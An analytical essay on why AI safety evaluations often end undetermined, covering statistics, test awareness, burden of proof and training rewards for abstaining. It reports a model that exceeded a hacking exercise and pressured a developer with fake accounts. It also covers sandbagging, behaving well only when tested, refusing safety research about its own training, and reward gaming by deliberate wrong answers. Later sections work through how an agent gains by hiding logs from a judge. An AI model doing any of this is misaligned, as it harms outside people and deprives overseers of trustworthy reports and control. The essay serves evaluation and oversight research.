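A single success shows that a model can do something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. The true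 rate of going beyond the exercise could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%, but no number of clean runs could now show that the model never does it.

If all 43 runs had been clean, the rate could still have been as high as 7%.

### The arithmetic of finding nothing

If a model fails all n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, or about 3/n.

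| Trials without a success | Upper bound on the success rate | Successes per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Even a 0.1% chance of success per attempt may be too high, because an attacker who can make 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator who runs ten tasks 30 times each has 300 trials, but if the model either can or can't do each task, repeating them adds almost no information. Ten independent failures give an upper bound of 26%.

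*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, treats the absence of a capability as a claim that needs its own statistical test. The evaluator first sets a maximum acceptable success rate, then checks whether the results justify concluding that the true rate is below it. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations that had reported no dangerous capability were underpowered for the policy claims made from them. The evaluators had run too few trials to have a good chance of establishing the claim, even if it was true.

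For example, 300 trials can show that a model's success rate is below 1% only if the model fails every trial. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% is below that limit, but it has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 trials, so the evaluator will usually reach a "could not determine" verdict.

Testing for several capabilities requires even more trials. If an evaluator checks ten and divides the 5% chance of error equally among them, each needs 528 trials without a success to establish a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a single capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also adapt Wald's sequential test, and their version reduces the average number of trials by up to 40% when the capability is absent.

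### Abilities that a test does not bring out

All these bounds apply to the model as the evaluator ran it. Someone with better tools or prompts may get much stronger performance from the same model.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited a common kind of memory bug in 5% of cases. Other researchers then gave the model a better scaffold, the software that supplies a model with tools and organises its work, and it succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt and in all of them with several attempts. A larger sample in the first test would only have made the 5% estimate more precise. Newer models' results can also depend on the scaffold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance on one task.

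Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds. This is right if an upper bound must cover everything the model could ever do. But to assess misuse, evaluators need to know only what attackers could get the model to do, and a developer has some advantages over attackers. It can test versions without safety training, or train a version specifically for the dangerous task. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested several versions, with and without safety training, and based its capability assessment on the highest scores any of them achieved. If evaluators try harder than any likely attacker and still fail, that is useful evidence that attackers would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but doubt that current evaluations are good enough, and the developer's advantage disappears if an attacker steals the model.

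For a model acting on its own, the relevant limit is how much of its own capability it can elicit. It might also fail deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. If it does, 3,000 failures put an upper limit only on how often it reveals the capability in tests, and its success rate elsewhere could be 100%. Further training can sometimes bring out a hidden capability, but the trainers need examples of the task done well, and they have none for an attack that no human has discovered.

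A model may help run its own evaluation. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could influence such tests, but considered the risk small for Opus 4.6.

### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test may behave well only because it is being tested, which can make good behaviour much weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, that a misaligned model would misbehave in 90% of the tests it doesn't recognise and in none of those it does, and that an aligned model never misbehaves.

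If the model never recognises tests, one clean result lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to 1.1%. If it recognises 80% of them, the same result lowers the probability only to 8.4%. Ten clean results would lower it to 1.5% if recognising one test did not make the model more likely to recognise the next. But if all ten tests contain the same clue that they are tests, the last nine results provide no further evidence.

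Apollo Research faced this problem when it tested Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one early version on January 24, 2026 and another two days later, less than two weeks before the release. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said that it might be in a test. Apollo judged that it could learn little more without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in a joint summary that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

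AISI tested an early version of the same model for three working days and also found no misconduct, but it reported this as a result: it had found no sabotage of AI safety research in its set of tasks. AISI warned that its tests might not accurately measure the model's tendency to sabotage, so the difference from Apollo's verdict is smaller than it seems. AISI's result applies only to the tasks it tested and leaves undetermined whether the model would sabotage real research.

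AISI's results also show why counting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor measure of evaluation awareness.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a test and a real conversation | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single test as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests least often but was the best at recognising them. An evaluator who discarded only the runs in which a model mentioned being tested would have kept nearly all of Opus 4.6's runs. Anthropic likewise found that the model often recognised tests without saying so. The company also repeated some tests while suppressing the model's internal representations of being evaluated. If a model behaves worse when these are suppressed, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising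 the test, although the suppression could also affect behaviour in other ways.

### AISI's attempt at realistic tests

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tries to make its tests harder to recognise. The model being tested acts as a research assistant inside an AI company, while a second model plays the user and invents the results of the tested model's commands. The researchers copied the tools and message formats of Claude Code to make the setting look real.

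To find out whether models could tell the simulation from real use, the researchers ran summaries of real coding tasks from AISI's own staff in it. They then showed models a simulated session and a real one and asked which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulated surroundings gave few clues about which session was the test.

The sabotage tasks were still easy to distinguish from real work because they involved unusually sensitive decisions. This may be unavoidable, but it may also matter less than it seems. If a real request to retrain a model's successor would look just as suspicious, the model might suspect a test in real use too, and its behaviour in the simulation would still be a fair guide. That argument holds only if the tested tasks resemble those the model will get in real use.

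An automated judge flagged a small share of the sessions as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model gave a reasonable justification for a poor choice. They concluded that the tests provide initial evidence against a tendency to sabotage in the four models tested: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5.

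Two of these models, Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview, often refused the tasks. Some refusals concerned research that would make models less inclined to preserve themselves, and others concerned the model's own training. A model that openly refuses has not sabotaged anything, but the evaluator doesn't learn what it would have done if it had accepted. In AISI's later comparison, Opus 4.5 refused safety research in 60% of interactions and Opus 4.6 in 26%, so a clean record for Opus 4.6 covers more work.

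When a model refuses or mentions a test, the second model can rewind the conversation and try a different approach. One session may then contain a branch in which the model mentions being tested and a later one in which it doesn't. That session scores zero if only the last branch counts, one if a mention in any branch counts, and a half if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues report all three measures. They also had no access to GPT-5's private reasoning, so finding no mentions from GPT-5 is weaker evidence than finding none from the Claude models would be.

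A model might also sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* acknowledges that its method could miss such behaviour. The institute plans to search more actively for failures while keeping the tests realistic.

Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look safer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four break-ins that happened after Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. A model that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests like AISI's, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains this. Until someone separates the two explanations, better test results don't establish an equal improvement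 in real use.

### Tests that are too easy

Tests can also fail to settle a question because the model does too well on them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find the upper limit of its capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It occasionally misread complicated instructions and, on a separate research task, made poor choices about what to measure. Occasional failures on the hardest available tasks don't show where the model's limit is. METR reported that it could not set an upper bound and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

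METR nevertheless gave a best guess that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on the mistakes it had seen, the trend across earlier models and some information from Anthropic. METR added that a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information. Readers can therefore distinguish its opinion from its "could not determine" verdict.

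*The perilous state of frontier AI* reports that METR was also unable to measure how long OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could work autonomously that month. Harder tasks can help, but evaluators have to build them faster than models learn to solve them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

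When tests cannot show whether a model is safe, evaluators rely more on other evidence. For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used mainly information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran only a few tests of its own. Such an assessment can be well informed, but it depends more on what the developer chooses to share. Later that month, METR (2026) said that its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 did not cover compliance with Anthropic's policy thresholds or the model's alignment, so the evaluation does not count as a pass on either.

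### Treating a possible danger as a real one

A company can respond to an undetermined verdict by acting as if the model were dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections against theft of the model and misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had the capability these protections were meant for, but could no longer clearly rule it out. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its safeguards for "high" biological capability to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

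Both companies treated an undetermined case as a fail, but neither withheld its product. This limited the downside of their caution, though filters against weapons research can also block legitimate work in biology. A safeguard also protects only where it is running, and the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers began in the same month that Anthropic released Opus 4. Companies should record why they applied a safeguard, because people may later assume that a test had found the capability if they don't.

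Anthropic treated two uncertain thresholds for Opus 4.6 differently. One concerned whether the model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic concluded that it could not, but the model's scores had roughly reached the level at which the benchmarks alone could no longer rule this out. Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic prepared a sabotage risk report that met the standard for a model above the threshold. It had promised to do this when it released the previous model, so that compliance would not depend on a difficult and subjective judgement.

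The other threshold concerned more advanced help with weapons. Anthropic wrote that ruling it out was "less clear" than it would like and that it had "a substantial degree of uncertainty". It still judged that the model was below the threshold and did not apply the next level of protection. A trial gave some support for this judgment, as people who used Opus 4.6 still made critical errors that left their protocols unworkable. But the company treated its remaining doubt as a pass, whereas on the first threshold it had prepared for a possible fail.

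### Treating a lack of evidence as safety

Summaries sometimes leave out uncertainty. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher, and reported that none of them believed it could. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined how the company reached that result.

Five employees first chose an answer other than the lowest one. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more sceptical on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question. METR summarised the results more accurately, saying that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% and one did not answer. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no", and METR expected it to correct this.

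The lowest available answer, "unlikely within 3 months", was too broad because it covered any chance below 50%. All fifteen employees could have believed that the chance was 40%, and the result would have been the same. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1% or letting people enter any percentage. It also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, since this can move the total in only one direction. However, METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them strongly.

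METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A search can also create false reassurance. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, which was in a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the missing set only while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Three was an accurate count of the incidents found in the first search, but not of all the incidents that had occurred.

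An estimate close to a limit can cause the same problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

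If an estimate of 1.97 has a standard error of 0.3 (a figure invented for illustration), there is a 46% chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic considered its estimate more likely to be too high than too low, which makes "below 2" the better guess, but still a guess. The public wording does not indicate how close the estimate was to 2.

### A best guess and the evidence for it

The case about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that unknown severe misalignment is very unlikely. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

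In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR affirmed that the risk was low but questioned the report's methodology. Both judgements can be right, because a weak argument can have a true conclusion. But if a method would give the same reassuring result whether the risk was low or high, that result is little evidence that the risk is low, just as no one could tell from the shortened log what the deleted database had held.

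Anthropic's case rests partly on limits to what its models can do and partly on safeguards that would reduce the harm. The models it covers include Mythos 5, and METR's testing in June could not establish limits on that model's capabilities. A verdict based on limited capability also has to be renewed for each stronger model, while one based on good safeguards might last longer.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single pass or fail would have hidden one of these conclusions, which are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger.

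Access affects how much an evaluator can establish. The October review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. For the November work, METR also saw extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so more access did not remove the uncertainty. Readers also have to trust METR's reading of the redacted evidence.

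METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says deep access let METR set a limit on the estimated risk in its earlier study of four AI companies, without the caveats that previous projects had needed. METR also argues that assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model on the day of its release. Regular assessments give evaluators time for the kind of experiments that Apollo could not develop in a few days.

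### The burden of proof

If most verdicts on advanced models are undetermined, most release decisions depend on the default. If the developer has the burden of proof, a model stays restricted until there is enough evidence that it is safe, whereas if critics have it, the company may release the model until somebody shows that it is dangerous.

The cost of each default depends on the size of the possible harm and its probability. All figures in the table are invented. Safeguards cost $100 million and prevent 80% of the harm, while withholding the model costs $2 billion in lost benefits and prevents all the harm.

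| Chance that the model is dangerous, and harm if it is | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, $10 billion | $50 million | $110 million | $2 billion |
| 5%, $10 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 5%, $1 trillion | $50 billion | $10.1 billion | $2 billion |

Each row has a different best action. A precautionary release, like those of 2025, is a sensible response to the second row but not to the third. Such a release also depends on the safeguards working. Filters can stop many people who want to misuse a model, but a misaligned model may try to get around the controls itself, so the 80% would be harder to justify.

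Barnett and Thiergart's argument supports placing the burden of proof on developers. If tests that don't find a capability cannot establish that it is absent, a rule that lets every model through until a test finds something will eventually let a dangerous one through. Developers also hold most of the evidence. An outside critic can hardly prove a danger from material that the company has redacted, so models will often pass if critics bear the burden.

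The main objection is that the demand may be impossible to meet. If no test can set an upper bound, requiring proof of safety would block every advanced model, including harmless and very useful ones. But the standard doesn't have to be proof. METR accepted that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low based on tests and months of experience. Developers can gain experience from public use only after release, so they need a way to gain it gradually, such as a limited release with close monitoring.

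Companies also object that stopping alone achieves little. Mowshowitz reports an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, who investigates AI companies' conduct, criticised Anthropic for dropping its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that the company can raise safety standards across the industry much more effectively if it remains among the leaders.

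In the third row of the table, this argument would weaken the case for withholding if a competitor would soon release an equally dangerous model. But the model would be no safer, and every leading company could use the same argument. If they all did, none would stop. Agreements or laws that apply to all developers would address the concern about competitors better than letting each company choose its own default.

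Flexibility helps because a rule written in 2024 may refer to a test that every model now passes. But a company that chooses its default after seeing the results can always choose the one that permits release, and it may have an interest in leaving the question open. Anthropic avoided part of this problem by promising in advance to write a sabotage report for each more capable frontier model, so it did not have to settle whether the model had crossed the threshold.

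## How rewards for abstaining change behaviour

A company may leave a question open because an undetermined verdict has milder consequences for it than a fail. AI models can learn to do the same, because developers train them by rewarding some outputs more than others. The reward for abstaining therefore affects how often a model abstains.

### A scoring rule for judges

Suppose a judge gains 1 point for a right verdict, gets 0 for abstaining and loses k points for a wrong verdict. If its more likely verdict has probability q of being right, giving that verdict earns q − k(1 − q) points on average. This is better than abstaining only if q exceeds k/(1 + k), which is Chow's rule with points in place of losses.

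| Penalty k for a wrong verdict | Confidence needed to decide | Average score for a verdict that is 60% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so the judge should never abstain | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

With a penalty of 1 or less, a judge choosing between pass and fail never gains by abstaining, because one of the two is at least 50% likely to be right. A model asked for a stranger's birthday can gain by abstaining, because its best guess may have only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

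Ordinary right-or-wrong grading deducts nothing for a wrong answer (k = 0). If a judge is certain about 80 of 100 cases and has even odds on the other 20, it scores 90 on average by guessing on those 20 and 80 by abstaining. If each wrong answer lost 3 points (k = 3), guessing would lower its average score to 60.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that grading answers only as right or wrong is one reason models state falsehoods confidently. They prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some credit, but possibly less than it would give a fair answer containing made-up facts.

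Kalai and colleagues propose adding instructions to the question that tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 75% confident, and that state the penalty for mistakes. (The paper gives this penalty as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.) If the penalty is unstated, whether a cautious or a bold model does best can depend on which penalty is assumed. The researchers want this change in the main benchmarks, because a few extra tests of honesty would not outweigh the many that reward guessing.

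Offering models the option to abstain can make them abstain more often without making them follow a stated confidence threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short factual questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the confidence required to answer from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

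The models' uncertainty about their own knowledge doesn't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it. Changing the threshold moved their choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with 100 for a model that followed the rule exactly. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that four frontier models in a later study by Kalai's group abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four scored worse than if they had always abstained.

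A developer can instead have software apply the threshold to the model's confidence, so that raising the threshold can never lead to more answers. This still requires good calibration. When Moon calibrated the confidence scores on one set of questions and used them on another, the result at a 75% threshold was worse than with the "I abstain" line alone.

### How training affects abstention

Training that rewards only correct answers can make models worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog, stating the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

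The researchers compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from. On questions where they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. Letting one of them reason for longer made it more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining. An instruction describing when to abstain did improve abstention.

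A later result is more mixed. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model standard training in mathematics and then tested it on AbstentionBench. The training lowered the model's F1 score for abstaining from 70.2 to 64.7 when the prompt invited abstention, but raised it from 54.2 to 60.8 when the prompt did not. First training the model to choose the more trustworthy of two pieces of reasoning added 5.6 points on abstention and 2.2 on mathematics over standard training alone. Although comparing reasoning is a judge's task, the researchers measured these gains on questions the model answered itself.

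### Separate rewards for abstaining

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. During training, the model writes several answers to each question, and the training favours those that score above the group's average. In a group containing only abstentions and wrong answers, the abstentions score above average, so the training favours them. If both earned −1, they would score the same and the training would favour neither.

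With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that could consult retrieved documents, this method cut wrong answers on one benchmark from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training on correctness alone produced more correct answers (60.3%) but also more wrong ones (39.5%), and the model almost never abstained.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. The second column follows from the rewards, and the rest are results for the trained models.

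| Reward for abstaining | Confidence above which answering pays | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Wei and colleagues consider 0 the best reward for abstaining, but their main measure is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which weights the two equally (k = 1). If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 would score highest. Developers should therefore base the reward on how much harm errors do in use. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that changing the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

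*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining on each question according to the model's confidence, which it estimates from the model's several attempts at that question. This method beat a fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, so the benefit of the added complexity is uncertain.

These experiments concern question answering and do not show that the same rewards would work for judges or monitors. TruthRL's rewards favour answering whenever confidence exceeds 50%. A pass-or-fail judge would have no reason to abstain under them, because one of its two verdicts always has at least a 50% chance of being right. A monitor would also need separate penalties for misses and false alarms. Training, like calibration, requires cases with known correct verdicts.

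### Models that stop answering

An ideal judge can use the scoring rule to decide when to abstain, but a model trained with that rule can end up abstaining on everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. The model is right on 95% of the easy half of its questions and 20% of the hard half, so answering earns an average of 0.8 points on an easy question and −2.2 on a hard one. Answering everything earns −0.7 per question, never answering earns 0, and answering only the easy half earns 0.4. But if training shifts the model's tendency to answer across all questions, the losses on hard questions also make it answer fewer easy ones. As answers become rare, the model has few chances to learn that answering easy questions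 earns points. Developers usually add a penalty for straying from the original model, but its pull back towards answering weakens at the same rate as those chances. The average reward still climbs from −0.7 towards 0, so the training appears to be working.

Che and colleagues observed a 1.5-billion-parameter model stop answering questions it could answer. On 500 such questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps, though it was still right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. In a control run without the rewards from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model also stopped answering, then began again more than 6,000 steps later. The researchers chose training questions on which answering everything would lose points, so a developer with easier questions may never see this behaviour. TruthRL's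 models did not stop answering under its main settings.

Inaccurate grading during training can make a model stop answering most questions. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule-based program, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. The program presumably marked many correct answers as wrong because of their wording, so that answering earned less reward on average than abstaining.

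Che and colleagues recommend making the model answer every training question and state its confidence, then applying the threshold for abstaining only when the model is in use. They score confidence as 1 minus the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model gets the highest average score by reporting its confidence honestly. With this method, their 7-billion-parameter model answered 98% of questions and was right on 94%.

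A reward for accurate confidence alone can be exploited. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average by reporting 30%, but it earns the full 1 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0%. Che and colleagues therefore add a reward for correct answers that outweighs the reward for confidence. The problem also occurs in practice. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), abstentions counted as wrong answers, and models trained with exploitable rewards abstained more as their accuracy fell. According to the researchers, the models were mostly using abstention as a way to be wrong on purpose.

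### Outputs the judge cannot assess

A judge's undetermined verdicts also affect the model it is grading. Suppose the model gets a reward of 1 for a pass, 0 for a fail and u for an output the judge cannot assess. A clear attempt with probability q of passing gets an average reward of q, so an unclear output gets a higher reward whenever u exceeds q.

If undetermined cases count as passes (u = 1), an unclear output never earns an agent less reward than a clear one. The agent could learn to write logs that exceed the judge's length limit, or to work where nothing is recorded. Google DeepMind's search for attacks on its probes exploited a rule of this kind by producing prompts that crashed the servers.

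With u = 0, the model gains nothing by being unclear, but it may learn to avoid good work that is hard to check. Suppose a careful method is right 90% of the time, but the judge can assess only half of its results, right or wrong. A cruder method is right 60% of the time and always easy to assess. The careful method earns an average reward of 0.45 and the crude one 0.60, so training favours the crude one. The rule-based grader in TruthRL had a similar effect. It penalised correct answers it didn't recognise, which made the model avoid answering.

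An intermediate value of u doesn't remove the problem. With u = 0.5, the careful method scores 0.70 and wins, but an agent now gains by being unclear on every task where its chance of success is below 50%. That chance can also change during a task, and the incentive to be unclear is strongest after serious failures, when oversight matters most. For example, an agent that has just deleted the wrong database has almost no chance of a pass, so even u = 0.1 would reward it for hiding the log.

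Penalties for violations further strengthen the incentive to produce unclear output. If a pass scores 1, a fail scores −3, and a clear attempt has a 60% chance of passing, the attempt earns −0.6 on average, so an unclear output does better even with u = 0. To remove the incentive completely, an unclear output must carry the same penalty as a fail. This is reasonable when the agent controls what the judge sees. If the company's own software cut off the log, the company should repair the logging and leave that case out of training.

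No published experiment seems to have trained a model against a judge that can abstain while varying u. The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the most reward, but not how easily a model would discover it.

### Juries and evaluators

Scottish criminal juries long had a third verdict, "not proven", which acquitted the accused just as "not guilty" did. In a study for the Scottish Government published in 2019, Ormston, Chalmers and colleagues had 969 people serve on 64 mock juries. Each jury watched a filmed rape or assault trial and then deliberated. Some juries could return any of the three verdicts, while others could return only guilty or not guilty.

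Jurors were less likely to favour a guilty verdict when "not proven" was available, so the option did more than relabel acquittals. They also disagreed about what it meant, and some saw it as a compromise that could end an argument. The trials were fictional, so the study can't show whether offering "not proven" led to more correct verdicts.

The Scottish Parliament voted to abolish the "not proven" verdict in 2025. Critics had argued that it stigmatised acquitted people and left victims without a clear answer, while defenders saw it as a safeguard against wrongful conviction. The same law raised the majority needed to convict from 8 of 15 jurors to 10. In AI evaluation too, adding a third verdict can shift the balance between the other two, especially if people interpret it in different ways.

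Evaluators may also have a motive to abstain. A wrong pass could ruin an evaluator's reputation, and a fail could end its access to the developer's models. An "inconclusive" verdict is likely to harm it much less. In terms of the scoring rule, k is high and abstaining carries no penalty, so at k = 9 even an evaluator who is 85% sure should abstain. The developer benefits too, because it can truthfully announce that no evaluator found the model dangerous.

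Forcing evaluators to choose between a pass and a fail would not give them more evidence. Apollo Research, for example, would have been guessing if it had passed or failed Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators can help readers tell an honest abstention from an evasive one by stating what evidence is missing and what they would conclude if they had to, as METR did for Mythos 5.

### Remedies for too much abstention

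One remedy is to penalize each abstention. In the TruthRL experiment, lowering the reward for abstaining from 0 to −0.5 reduced abstentions by 8.6 percentage points. Wrong answers rose by 7.5 points and right answers by only 1.1, so the penalty mostly replaced abstentions with wrong answers. A sensible penalty equals the cost of the next step, such as a reviewer's time. A larger penalty pushes the judge to guess in cases where review would be worth the cost.

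A quota instead limits the total number of abstentions. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a softer version for search agents, in which a penalty adjusts the reward for abstaining based on the model's behaviour across a whole batch of questions. This can prevent a model from abstaining on everything, but a strict quota is risky. If a fault cuts off 300 of 1,000 logs and the monitor may abstain on only 100 cases, it has to guess on at least 200. A company would do better to let the monitor exceed the limit and investigate when it does.

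Requiring a reason makes unjustified abstention easier to detect. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains models to explain why a question has no answer and compares the explanation with a reference. *EARS* (2026), which concerns agents that handle part of a larger system's work, uses a judge to sort abstentions into categories and revises the judge's instructions until its labels agree well enough with human labels. Both methods need examples with known reasons. Some reasons are much easier to verify than others. Software can confirm that a log stops at character 2,000, but a model could give "the situation was ambiguous" as its reason in almost any case.

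A company or regulator can stop an undetermined verdict from becoming permanent by setting a deadline and announcing in advance what will happen if the question is still open then. This default determines who gains from delay. If the model is released at the deadline, the developer can benefit by withholding evidence. If it stays restricted, the developer has a reason to supply the evidence quickly, but an evaluator who opposes the release could stall. This is an argument for placing the burden of proof on whoever controls the missing evidence, provided the evaluator must say early what it needs.

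Audits test whether a judge's abstentions were justified. The auditor takes a random sample of undetermined cases and tries to settle them with better evidence, such as full server logs. The auditor can also insert cases with known answers, some with complete evidence and some without. A good judge should decide the cases with complete evidence and abstain on the rest. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) uses the same distinction in training, rewarding abstention on questions that lack information and penalising it on answerable ones.

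Audits can also deter agents from hiding evidence. If u is 0.5 and a clear attempt has a 10% chance of passing, an agent gains 0.4 points by being unclear. If the company audits 5% of unclear outputs, the penalty for deliberate concealment would have to exceed 8 points to outweigh this gain. If it audits 20%, the penalty would only have to exceed 2 points. Both figures assume the auditor always recognises concealment, which is difficult if the agent has destroyed the only record. The company should therefore keep a copy of the logs where the agent cannot change them.
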